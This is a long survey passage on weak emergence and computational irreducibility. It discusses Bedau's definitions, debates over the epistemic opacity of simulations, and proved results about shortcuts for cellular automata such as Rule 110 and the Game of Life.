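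The difference doesn't depend on who is making the prediction. But nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, although most computer scientists believe it. Huneman acknowledged that he was assuming P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that would imply this. He added that even if the conjecture were false, the harder systems would remain incommensurably harder because NP is strictly included in PSPACE, but that strict inclusion is also unproved.

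The result also rules out fewer shortcuts than it may seem to. Simulating the machines takes T steps, which would be polynomial if the input size were T. The input must therefore contain T written in digits, so that a million has size seven. The result would then exclude enormous speedups like the one for Rule 90, but not a method that needs only the square root of T steps.

### Accidental gliders and glider guns

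Bedau thought some weakly emergent properties are autonomous in a deeper sense than others. Suppose an irregular heap of cells in the Game of Life happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of each cell involved, and Bedau calls the autonomy of this glider stream "merely epistemological". If a glider gun emits the same six gliders, the stream also has a more general explanation, because guns always emit evenly spaced gliders. Many different arrangements of cells are guns, and the stream would have been the same if another gun of the right type had produced it.

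Bedau's best reply to the objection that this is circular is that guns have something in common besides their output on this one occasion. Indefinitely many different arrangements are guns, and one generalisation covers them all. Traffic jams are similar, because almost any set of cars will produce one once traffic is dense enough. The objection arises because the heap would still have emitted its gliders after any change that left the important cells alone, just as the gun would still have fired the same gliders after any change that left it a gun.

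But these generalisations also provide shortcuts, because the regularity that makes a gun's behaviour robust makes most of the simulation unnecessary. One of Bedau's guns fires every 46 steps. If it returns to its starting arrangement after one full cycle, it will fire a million gliders in 46 million steps, provided that nothing gets in the way, so only the first 46 steps need simulating.

### What counts as a simulation

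The definition is only as clear as the word "simulation". Berenstain cites Baker's 2010 suggestion to read it as "iterating the microdynamic", which means applying the rule for the parts one time step after another. This reading fits Bedau's examples well, but in several cases it leaves unclear what counts as simulation.

Even for the R pentomino, simulation alone cannot show that growth has stopped for good. Running the pattern for 1,103 steps, or for a thousand more, shows only what happens in those steps. To conclude that it will never grow again, one has to argue that blocks stay as they are, that blinkers keep blinking and that the escaping gliders will never hit anything. That argument covers infinitely many steps without simulating them. Bedau can reply that simulation is still indispensable, since nobody would know which objects to argue about without running the pattern first. His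 definition then has to mean that every derivation includes a simulation, which is weaker than saying that the derivation is a simulation.

It is also unclear how large the parts and the time steps should be. An automaton's rule seems to settle this, but one could treat the table for the Game of Life as a new rule with steps twice as long, which would make using the table a simulation rather than a shortcut. Air and water have no built-in time steps. Any step a weather modeller chooses leaves something out, and a simulation that left nothing out would be a copy of the weather.

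Bedau's spectrum suggests measuring how much simulation a property requires, not just whether it requires any. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* describes Paul Hovda's 2008 definition, which measures the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact, as the most precise of this kind.

This amount depends on which methods of proof one allows. For example, one might want to know where a glider on an otherwise empty grid will be after four million steps. If the derivation can only update particular cells, it has to go through all four million steps. With mathematical induction, one can check four steps, note that the same thing will happen wherever the glider is, and conclude that it will have moved a million cells along its diagonal. The problem goes well beyond gliders, since Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that moving to a stronger logical system can make some proofs enormously shorter.

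A defender of the measure could hope that different systems of proof will at least agree on which of two facts takes more simulation, or could fix a single system and accept that the amounts are relative to it. Either option would make the measure precise but weaken the claim about any possible derivation, because a supercalculator that had to simulate in one system might have a short proof in another.

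### Keeping out random noise

If being derivable only by simulation is enough for emergence, many random-looking states count as emergent. Berenstain gives an example from Humphreys in which an automaton goes from one random state to another through a series of random states. If the connections between the states are complicated enough, the final state is weakly emergent on Bedau's definition, though nothing worth explaining has appeared.

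Huneman faced the same difficulty and began by distinguishing two senses of "incompressible". A sequence is incompressible, or random, in the sense of Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin if no program much shorter than the sequence produces it. Weak emergence depends instead on how many steps it takes to reach the result, and even a very short program can take a very long time. A pattern can therefore be orderly and easy to describe once it exists, even if nobody could have reached it without simulation.

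Huneman then argued that emergence belongs to processes, not to patterns. If a row of cells alternates between 1 and 0, and every cell flips at each step, the row at step n depends only on whether n is odd or even. The same blinking pattern appears in a model of how local customs spread among people who imitate their neighbours. Huneman counts it as emergent there, because there was no shortcut for computing the process that led to it.

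This also gave Huneman a reply to Joshua Epstein, who had argued that emergence is either impossible or trivial. Epstein reasoned that an adequate description of a bee includes how it interacts with other bees, so a full description of the bees already yields the hive. In that sense, everything a model does follows from its parts. Huneman agreed, but pointed out that some outcomes can be derived by a shorter deduction, while others can be derived only by letting all the parts act. He counted only the second kind as emergent. The blinking row has a shorter deduction, so not every outcome is emergent.

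To exclude the noise, Huneman used a technique that James Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed for analysing automata. A filter removes regions that repeat a simple pattern, called domains, and leaves the boundaries between them, which often move and collide like particles. Huneman proposed using these structures to pick out the interesting processes among those that need simulation. One such filter finds no clear structure in Rule 22 when the automaton starts from random cells. He said the method would exclude many random outcomes but not necessarily all of them.

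Berenstain instead adds a requirement to the definition. A large-scale state must be underivable except by simulation, and it must also be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. Listing every cell takes 144 bits, and she says that naming only the black ones takes 29, which is far too few. Seven bits can distinguish only 128 cells, so naming each black cell takes eight, or 224 bits in all, which is more than the full list. A more efficient code can specify which 28 cells are black in about 99 bits, so the grid is compressible, but much less so than she suggests.

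Her requirement has a more serious problem. She measures a state's compressibility by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the states that a short rule produces from a short starting pattern are compressible. Rule 30, run for a million steps from a single black cell, produces a row about two million cells wide that looks mostly random, but the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps specify it completely. The row is therefore highly compressible, and the requirement doesn't exclude it. The requirement can make a difference only when the starting cells have no short description.

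Berenstain also draws on James Ladyman and Don Ross, who require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it reliably extends to unobserved cases. This comes closer to explaining why gliders are interesting and noise isn't. But it brings back the difficulty with the glider gun, because anyone who can project a pattern forward doesn't have to simulate it. Huneman's particles raise the same difficulty, since following a few of them takes less work than updating every cell.

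The two requirements are compatible if they apply at different times. We may need a simulation to discover that a pattern will form, even if a simple law describes what it does afterwards. The R pentomino seems to be an example. As far as anyone knows, finding out what it leaves behind takes 1,103 steps of simulation or something close to it, but a short argument is then enough to predict every later step.

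### An argument from the halting problem to strong emergence

Bedau distinguished weak emergence from strong emergence. In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025) argue that limits on computation could also lead to strong emergence. They assume that the universe is a computer, or runs on one, and that it can carry out only a finite number of steps in its lifetime. Some programs would eventually halt, but only after more steps than that. They argue that, for some of these programs, nothing inside the universe can work out from the bottom up that they halt.

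A questioner with modest computing power could still verify a claim that a program halts. In *MIP\* = RE*, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that the questioner can do this by interrogating several provers, who share entangled quantum particles but may not communicate. The check takes the same short time however long the program would run. Murialdo and colleagues compare the check to a blind woman testing a man who says that her two marbles differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks him which is which. He could pass once by luck, but the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

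Now suppose a robot carries out the check and moves only if the claim passes. Its behaviour depends on its hardware, its inputs, and the fact that the program halts. Nobody inside the universe could have derived that fact, yet it has physical effects. Murialdo and colleagues call such facts "ethereal information" and regard their influence as strong emergence.

The last of the argument's six conditions is that the answer must be discoverable without help from outside the universe. Murialdo and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. They imagine a person or machine complex enough to acquire a property "O", which lets it produce correct answers to halting problems in a way that no one could explain from its parts. They also describe a test that could make someone more confident that they are not a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by chance in empty space. The test is meant to show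 that people can discover things they couldn't derive, but it doesn't answer any halting problem.

The case Murialdo and colleagues describe goes beyond Bedau because a simulation can always derive a weakly emergent property, but no simulation of their case would fit inside the universe. They accept, however, that the lower-level facts probably entail the answer, so a larger computer could find it. Their case therefore matches the slightly stronger grade of weak emergence on Bedau's spectrum, for which the simulation exists but is too long to carry out. Strong emergence in Bedau's sense requires causal powers that no amount of computing could derive from the parts.

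Property "O" also fits badly with the assumption that the universe computes each of its states from the one before, apart from random inputs. If a machine in such a universe outputs that a program halts, either the universe's computation produced that output, and so derived the answer from the bottom up, or chance produced it and it was correct only by luck. Murialdo and colleagues allow that, if all six conditions held, the right conclusion might be that the universe is not a computer of this kind.

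Another difficulty is that for some programs that halt, the provers would need more entanglement than a finite universe can hold, so nobody in that universe could carry out the verification. If a fixed amount of entanglement were enough for every program that halts, one could solve the halting problem by searching through everything the provers could do with that amount, but Turing showed that no algorithm can solve it.

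## 2004 to 2021: whether the lack of a shortcut makes a process opaque

Bedau's definition concerns which derivations exist. Whether a process is opaque also depends on who is trying to know it, just as a wall that is opaque to the eye can let radio waves through. Humphreys introduced the term "epistemically opaque" for computer simulations in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, and philosophers of science have disagreed since then about what it should mean.

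### Humphreys's definitions

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) quotes the passage by Humphreys that started the debate. Humphreys wrote that in many simulations, the relationship between the first and last states is opaque because people can't directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulation raised few if any new philosophical problems. The paper added a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X exactly when "it is impossible, given the nature of X," for X to know them all. Humphreys said that what counts as relevant depends on the kind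 of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

Plain opacity can go away. For example, someone who doesn't know how a program sorts a list can read the code. Essential opacity lasts as long as the agent's nature stays the same. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, describes an agent's nature as setting a lower limit on how far opacity can fall for that agent. An agent with a different nature may not face essential opacity, so a process could be essentially opaque to every human being but perfectly transparent to Bedau's supercalculator.

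Humphreys held that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. He also dismissed appeals to what is possible only in principle. When Frigg and Reiss imagined a future computer that calculates every state in no time, he called the suggestion a "philosophical fantasy". Opacity in principle is a much stronger claim than his, because it has to hold for any reasoner and not only for human beings.

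Humphreys connected opacity with weak emergence. In agent-based models, many individuals, such as drivers on a road, each follow simple rules, and large-scale patterns appear when someone runs the model. He cited Bedau's 1997 paper and wrote that such patterns "can only be arrived at by simulation". But he listed the need to run the model and the inaccessibility of its details as separate features, and didn't derive one from the other.

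### What a formula would change

Frigg and Reiss also suggested that if mathematicians invented new functions that solved a currently intractable model, the model would still relate to the world in the same way. Humphreys disagreed, writing that once analytic solutions were available, the epistemic opacity of the relation between the model and its application "would disappear".

This is hard to reconcile with Humphreys's stronger definition. Discovering a formula doesn't change human nature, so if a formula that people can find and use removes the opacity, then people could have known everything relevant all along, and the opacity was never essential. Humphreys could reply that the formula provides a different process and that the old simulation is still as hard to survey as before, but then nobody needs to survey it. Anyone who thinks the route from a model to its result is essentially opaque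 to humans has to claim that there is no shortcut humans could use, not just that the simulation is long.

San Pedro illustrates this with a pendulum. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g the strength of gravity and L the pendulum's length. San Pedro solves this numerically, which by Humphreys's standard is an opaque process. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the solution of the simplified equation is the familiar cosine formula, with √(g/L) as the rate of swing. San Pedro regards this route as fully transparent. He concludes that opacity comes in degrees and that expert knowledge can reduce it, sometimes to nothing. He also considers the objection that the expert knowledge may only have absorbed the opacity, since it can be opaque itself.

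His example is better than he realises. He says that standard analytic methods can't solve the full equation, but mathematicians have had an exact solution since the nineteenth century, which uses elliptic functions. Someone who knew only sines and cosines would wrongly conclude that large swings have to be simulated.

### The argument from irreducibility to opacity in principle

Suppose that some process really has no shortcut. One can then try to combine Bedau's claim with Humphreys's to reach a conclusion about every reasoner:

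1. The only way to derive the result is to run the process.
2. Nobody can survey all the steps of the run.
3. Anyone who can't survey all the steps can't know why the result holds.
4. So nobody can know why the result holds.

The claim that one has to run the process means that every derivation is long. Whether it is also true that nobody can survey the steps depends on how much agents can take in. If "nobody" means no human being, the argument shows at most that the process is essentially opaque to humans. If it means no possible reasoner, the claim is false for any run that ends, because the supercalculator gets its answer by going through every step. The argument therefore doesn't show that the process is opaque to a reasoner who can survey long derivations, even if the process is fully irreducible.

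Any given reasoner, however fast and patient, will find some runs of an irreducible process too long to follow. But a reasoner twice as fast can follow a run twice as long, so it doesn't follow that some run is too long for every reasoner. Physics may limit what anyone in our universe can compute, but that would be a limit on speed and memory, and opacity in principle is supposed to remain even without such limits.

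Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, defined fundamental opacity, a notion that comes closer to what the argument needs. Beisbart notes that their definition quantifies over agents instead of concerning one agent X. The demon in their title is the intellect Laplace imagined, which also inspired Bedau's supercalculator. Boge and Grünke looked for fundamental opacity in particle physics, where researchers rely on both simulations and machine learning. They classed the opacity of the simulations as contingent and traced it to complexity, which would not hinder a demon that can follow any number of steps.

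Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, summarises their conclusion that the opacity of simulations does not in principle prevent us from gaining knowledge from them, but that machine learning might involve fundamental opacity, because of doubts about what a trained model has learned. So the philosophers who defined opacity for agents in general did not find it in simulations, the case that irreducibility was supposed to cover.

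### Four things an agent may lack

"Knowing why the result holds" also conflates several things. Someone faced with an irreducible process may lack advance knowledge of the result, a check of every step, an explanation of this particular result, or a general law that covers other cases. One run of the R pentomino in the Game of Life, from five live cells to the end of its growth at step 1,103, is enough to distinguish these. This assumes, for the sake of argument, that the run has no shortcut.

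Even if no one can derive an irreducible process's result in substantially fewer steps than a simulation takes, a fast enough simulation can give the result in advance. Humphreys pointed out that a prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting. But some simulations run much faster than the process they predict. Conway did his first experiments with the Game of Life by hand, as Humphreys mentions. Today a computer could finish the R pentomino's run in a fraction of a second, so someone working through it on squared paper could learn the result months before reaching it.

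When growth stops, the debris, excluding escaped gliders, fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells, or 5,559 cells. Updating that many cells 1,103 times takes about 6.1 million updates. A person checking every step at one update per second, eight hours a day, would need seven months. Checking a recorded run is easier, because people can check different steps at the same time without waiting for earlier ones. If 1,103 people each received two successive pictures, they could check the whole run in about an hour and a half.

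So the R pentomino's run isn't essentially opaque in this respect, even to humans, whether or not it is irreducible. A million steps of Rule 90 involve a trillion updates, far too many for anyone to check by hand, although Rule 90 has an excellent shortcut. People's ability to check every step depends on the number of steps, which irreducibility doesn't determine.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 that opacity is simply this inability to check. According to Beisbart, they call a process opaque to an agent who lacks access to all the steps of the justification and "can't survey" them. The idea of surveyability comes from Thomas Tymoczko's discussion of the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to examine more than a thousand configurations.

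Their proposal fixes a weakness that Beisbart finds in Humphreys's definition. If the "relevant elements" of a simulation are large, such as the state of the climate in each year, a scientist can learn them all from the output because there are few of them. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Surveyability avoids this dilemma because a human can't check all of a long computation by hand, however it is divided up.

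People can know the result of a computation they are unable to survey. Durán and Formanek argued that opaque simulations can still produce knowledge. Modellers routinely test their programs on problems whose solutions they already know, and computer scientists have found ways to check some long computations with far less computation than repeating them would take.

Newman (2016), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, went further and blamed the trouble on modellers who had not adopted sound software engineering, rather than on anything in human nature. "Technical debt" is programmers' term for the extra work that quick fixes create later by making a program harder to correct and maintain. Careful design and testing can reduce it, which could make a great difference for a large climate model. Good engineering makes a program easier to understand and its errors easier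 to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps in a correct run. Even if a program for the Game of Life fits on one page and contains no errors, one would still have to run it to find out what happens.

Beisbart reports that Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster argued in 2018 that opacity is peculiar to simulations only if it is understood in a mathematical sense. Other kinds of opacity occur elsewhere in science. For example, a particle accelerator, like a large simulation, may need experts from several fields, none of whom understands all of it. In the Game of Life, one person can completely understand the rule, the program and the starting pattern. If anything about the R pentomino is still opaque to that person, the opacity must be mathematical.

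Beisbart thinks that something can be opaque even after a complete check. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has verified them all. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping that those values are the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point, that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would leave a mountain of tape, and it isn't clear how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

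Beisbart therefore defines opacity by how difficult it is for average scientists to know and understand why an outcome arose when they have built and run the simulation for the first time. This difficulty comes in degrees. He mentions the Game of Life, where the rule and the states are simple but simulations still seem opaque because people find it hard to understand how their outcomes arise.

He takes his account of understanding largely from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an outcome arose can work out how it would change if the conditions were slightly different, and which conditions would have led to a different outcome. For the R pentomino, this means being able to say what one extra live cell at the start would have done, or which similar pattern would have stopped growing at step 500.

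Irreducibility does make these questions harder to answer. If Life has no shortcut for such patterns, answering the question about an extra cell requires a new run, and finding a pattern that stops at step 500 may require a great many. But the supercalculator could do all these runs in what would look to us like an instant.

Beisbart considers the objection that scientists can simply run their simulations again. One of his replies is that this takes too much computing time. His example is a climate model from the British Met Office, which projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists would have to rerun the model to find out how a different treatment of clouds would change that figure, and even a low-resolution version took about four hours of computing time to simulate one month. This reply has little force for the R pentomino, which a computer can simulate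 in a fraction of a second. Beisbart also says that scientists who practise with reruns mostly learn the direction of an effect, not its size. He leaves open whether a scientist and her computer should count as a single agent.

None of this is opacity in principle, and Beisbart wasn't looking for it. He refused to define opacity as an impossibility, because nobody could ever overcome such opacity. Irreducibility rules out a complete explanation that is also short, but a long one that follows the cells step by step still exists. So do short, partial explanations. For example, someone can explain a glider by describing the collision that produced it, without going back to the original five cells.

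Someone who knows everything about one run may still not know what the next will do. All Life and Spreading Life each have a general law that covers every starting pattern. But the Game of Life is universal, so no single procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever die out. This limit applies to any computing reasoner, including the supercalculator as long as it is a computer. It follows from universality and the halting problem, and does not establish anything about the R pentomino in particular.

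If the rule of Life is irreducible, and not just one run of it, then no exact law can quickly give the state of every pattern at every step. Weaker laws are still possible. For example, no pattern can spread by more than one cell per step in any direction, because a dead cell needs live neighbours to come alive.

Whether to call the lack of a quick exact law "opacity" is partly a matter of words, but there is a good reason not to. A reasoner could know the rule, have checked every step, be able to answer any question about a different starting state by running the rule, and have a proof that no faster method exists. Since no shorter derivation exists, this reasoner isn't missing one, whereas someone who had never heard of elliptic functions was missing the exact solution for a pendulum's large swings. A process with an undiscovered shortcut therefore has more hidden in it than a process with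 no shortcut.

### What the observer already knows

Bedau said that even a supercalculator would have to simulate a weakly emergent system. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, examined this claim with a mathematical model of an observer. Their observer is a computer with two tapes. One receives what the observer learns by observing the system, and the other holds a formal theory, the axioms from which the observer reasons. A system's behaviour is emergent for this observer if the shortest program that would produce it, given everything the observer has, is longer than a fixed allowance. The allowance covers differences between ways of measuring information, errors of observation and processing overhead.

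On this definition, Bedau's claim arguably holds if all observers have the same theory and the same allowances, but it is false if they may have any theory. The information that one observer lacks about a finite stretch of behaviour is finite, so one can add it to the axioms of a second observer, who then computes the behaviour without simulating the system.

Abrahão and Zenil use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to show how much a theory can matter. If these axioms are consistent, an observer who has only them will search forever for a proof that they never lead to a contradiction, while an observer who has their consistency as an extra axiom can prove it at once.

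The second observer's advantage is like taking "the R pentomino stops growing" as a premise, which Bedau's wording excludes. But the result shows that Bedau needs this exclusion, because his claim can't hold for every possible reasoner regardless of what they already know.

It is less clear that Abrahão and Zenil have captured weak emergence, though they argue that their notion is equivalent to Bedau's. They measure the length of programs, while Bedau's idea concerns the number of steps. The rule of the Game of Life, the five starting cells and the number of steps, 1,103, together specify the R pentomino's whole run. An observer who knows these has all the information needed to determine the run, but still has to compute it step by step. Huneman had already distinguished incompressibility in program length from incompressibility in the number of steps in 2008.

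Abrahão and Zenil also prove that some systems eventually become emergent for every observer, whatever the observer's theory. That sounds much more like opacity in principle. Their example comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, in which random mutations change a program and the fitter version survives. After t mutations, the information in the program's output is expected to be at least on the order of the cube root of t, so it eventually exceeds the information in any fixed theory.

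But observers of this system lack facts, because they don't know which mutations will occur. Bedau counts the outcomes of chance events among the micro facts, so his supercalculator would have them. An automaton that runs undisturbed from a finite pattern can't outgrow its observers in the same way. Its state is always specified by the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps, and the number one million takes only seven digits to write.

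## 2004 to 2026: what has been proved about shortcuts

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 or Rule 110 is irreducible in the sense Wolfram intended. Mathematicians have proved several weaker results, some outright and others only by assuming a widely believed conjecture. Most of these build on Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal.

### Rule 110 and parallel computers

In 2004 Cook published, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, a proof he had worked out while assisting Wolfram with *A New Kind of Science*. It shows that Rule 110 can simulate a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer. The system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words, which it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. With the string 10 and the list 01, 1, the first step gives 001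 and the second gives 01. With a suitable list and starting string, such a system can carry out any computation.

Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that the starting row needs a central pattern, with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another to its right. According to the Esolang wiki article *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is still universal if only finitely many cells start black.

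Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, replaced Cook's exponentially slow construction with a much faster one. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), it needs on the order of t³ log t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, and a later version needs t² log t. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps of Rule 110 simulate about 340 steps of the machine with the later version, compared with about twenty with Cook's construction.

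This efficiency allowed Neary and Woods to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it using very little memory. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) specifies that the input is a starting row and the number t written in unary, as t marks. The input is therefore at least t symbols long, so simulation, which takes about t² updates, runs in polynomial time.

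P-completeness matters mainly for parallel computers. Half a million processors can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds is the sequential depth, but the total work is still about a million additions. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve with a sequential depth of at most some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC. Simulating t steps of Rule 110 with one processor per cell has a sequential depth of t.

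Rule 110's prediction problem is P-complete, so if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC are different, but nobody has proved it. In the notes to his 2002 book, Wolfram wrote that he "strongly" suspected that both Rule 30 and Rule 110 lie outside NC. He is right about Rule 110 if P and NC are different. No proof of P-completeness exists for Rule 30.

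A rule can be P-complete even if it looks simple. In an automaton called Life Without Death, a cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and no cell ever dies. *Life Without Death is P-complete* proves that predicting this automaton is as hard, in this sense, as any problem in P. Cells in Bedau's Spreading Life never die either, but its growth is easy to predict.

Even if P and NC are different, P-completeness rules out only drastic parallel speedups. A parallel method that needed √t sequential steps to predict t steps would cut a million steps to a thousand without putting the problem in NC. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs a P-complete automaton designed to be slow, taking nᵏ steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine. If k is 2 and the starting pattern encodes the machine, anyone who knows how the automaton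 works can replace a million of its steps with a thousand steps of the machine.

Neither universality nor P-completeness implies that a system can only be predicted by simulating every step, or that doing so is the best method, but some papers claim otherwise. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), on serial computation in machine learning, argues that because Rule 110 is universal, finding a cell's state "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017), on machines that crawl over a grid and change its cells, concludes from P-completeness that step-by-step simulation is the best possible method.

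Every elementary automaton allows a small speedup that grows with the length of the run, so Rucker's suggestion that a better machine could only divide the time by a fixed factor isn't quite right. A lookup table that advances ten steps at a time has about 2.1 million entries, which is small compared with the trillion updates in a run of a million steps. A run of a trillion steps takes 10²⁴ updates, which makes it practical to use a table that advances twenty steps at a time, with about 2.2 trillion entries. The speedup grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the method assumes a computer that can look up any entry in one step.

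### Problems that certainly take a long time

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. This result, the time hierarchy theorem, doesn't depend on any conjecture. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n² (Zwirn and Delahaye, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, 2011).

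The proof resembles Turing's argument about halting. Let D be a program that reads the text of another program, n symbols long, and runs that program on its own text for up to n³ steps. If the other program answers yes or no within that time, D gives the opposite answer. Now suppose that a program S always gave the same answers as D but took only n² steps. Given the text of S, D has enough time to run S to the end, and then it gives the opposite answer. So S disagrees with D after all. (If the text of S is too short for this to work, one can pad it with comments.)

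So no program can reproduce all of D's answers in n² steps. The theorem shows that some problems have no large shortcut for any reasoner that computes.

Rule 110 has no shortcut as good as Rule 90's that works for every starting pattern, whether or not P equals NC. A Turing machine can run for 2ⁿ steps on an input of n symbols, and Neary and Woods's construction lets Rule 110 imitate that run in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of 2ⁿ. If we could predict Rule 110's state after t steps as quickly as Rule 90's, with an amount of work that depends on the number of digits in t and not on t itself, we could find the outcome of any such run in a number of steps polynomial in n. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out.

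The argument does not rule out more modest shortcuts, such as a method that predicts a million steps of Rule 110 in a few hundred steps. It also does not rule out particular starting patterns that are easy to predict.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular natural process is irreducible. D is a program contrived to contradict other programs. To apply the result to a storm, we would have to show that storms can carry out arbitrary computations efficiently, and that the storms we want to predict are carrying out hard ones.

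### A formal definition

Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that also captures the idea that one must pass through all the intermediate states, but they realised that requiring exactly the same states would be too strict. For example, a program could simulate Rule 30 with black and white swapped, and swap them back only in the last row. It would never produce any of the earlier rows of Rule 30, but it would not be a shortcut.

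Their definition therefore allows approximations:

1. An enumerating machine for an automaton takes a number n and writes out rows 1 to n in order. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient such machine takes, ignoring constant factors.
2. A machine approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to row n, it writes down data r₁, r₂ and so on, in order, and one fixed program P can turn each rᵢ into row i in a short time F(i).
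3. "Short" means that F(n) divided by T(n)/n, the average time per row, shrinks towards zero as n grows.
4. The automaton is computationally irreducible exactly when every machine that computes row n for every n is an approximation of this kind.

Zwirn and Delahaye proved that, if an automaton meets this definition, no machine that computes every row can be faster than the most efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any machine M that computes the rows writes down the data r₁, r₂ and so on. Inserting P after each of these to write out the actual row turns M into an enumerating machine and adds only a vanishing share of T(n). The new machine can't be faster than the most efficient enumerating machine, so M can't be much faster than it either.

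The theorem is correct, but most of the difficulty lies in showing that an automaton meets the definition, which requires proving a claim about every possible machine. The 2011 version of the definition also has a flaw. For Rule 30, T(n) grows like n², so the average time per row grows like n, and P must take much less time than that. But row n is about 2n cells wide, so swapping the colours of its cells takes about 2n steps. The colour-swapping program therefore doesn't count as an approximation, and taken literally, the definition excludes Rule 30 and every other rule like it. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn 2023) fixes this by letting P take up to a constant multiple of the average time. The theorem still holds because constant factors don't affect it.

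The definition of computational irreducibility also assumes that a fastest program exists. As Zwirn (2013) points out in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. These problems are artificial, and Zwirn restricts the definition to functions that have a fastest program.

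Zwirn and Delahaye left it as an open problem to prove that any explicit process is irreducible, and they listed six candidates. Four of these already seem to have shortcuts:

- **2ⁿ in decimal digits.** Writing out every power up to 2ⁿ takes about 0.15n² digits. Repeated squaring skips most of the powers and, with a fast method of multiplication, takes far fewer steps than that when n is large.
- **n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n.** One can multiply the numbers in groups of similar size without ever computing most of the smaller factorials.
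- **The nth prime.** Lagarias and Odlyzko's method counts primes without listing them, and one can use it to find the nth prime.
- **The sequence in which each x is followed by 4x(1 − x), rounded to a fixed number of digits.** Only finitely many values are possible, so the sequence eventually repeats, and after that one only needs to know how far n is into the cycle.

The other two candidates are Rule 30 and Rule 110. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet proved the irreducibility of Rule 110 or of Langton's ant. Langton's ant is an automaton in which an "ant" walks over a grid, turning left or right depending on the colour of each square and changing that colour. On an empty grid, the ant wanders for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight path by repeating the same 104 moves forever. Once it starts repeating, its path is easy to predict, so the ant is a poor candidate from this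 starting point.

### What constant factors hide

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that definitions like this one limit prediction only in the very long run. He compares a plain and a wasteful method of computing how bacteria double. Their running times grow in the same way, so the definition treats them as equally fast. But the plain method always finishes first, so it can predict the wasteful method's result. If a natural process resembles the wasteful method, we can predict it even though it counts as irreducible.

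Zwirn and Delahaye couldn't have avoided this by counting constant factors. They cite a theorem that for any Turing machine with several tapes, another machine can do the same computation faster by any fixed factor, apart from the time needed to read the input, by handling many symbols at once. If halving the number of steps counted as a shortcut, almost every long computation would have one.

The restriction to long runs is a bigger problem, especially for Bedau. Zwirn and Delahaye acknowledge that the fastest program for any single finite result is one that prints it, so the R pentomino's 1,103 steps can't be irreducible on such a definition. Only an infinite family of questions can be, such as the state of every starting pattern at every step. Bedau's wording excludes a program with a stored answer, but it does this by limiting what the program may start from, not how fast it runs.

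Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection is decisive for a forecaster, because a method a thousand times faster than the process is fast enough. It matters less for opacity in principle. If a computation is hard to understand because it is long, one a thousand times shorter that grows at the same rate will eventually be just as hard to understand.

### Short descriptions and long computations

Huneman distinguished the length of a description from the number of steps needed to carry it out. Logical depth, a measure the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, combines the two. It is roughly the time a universal computer takes to produce a string of symbols from its shortest description.

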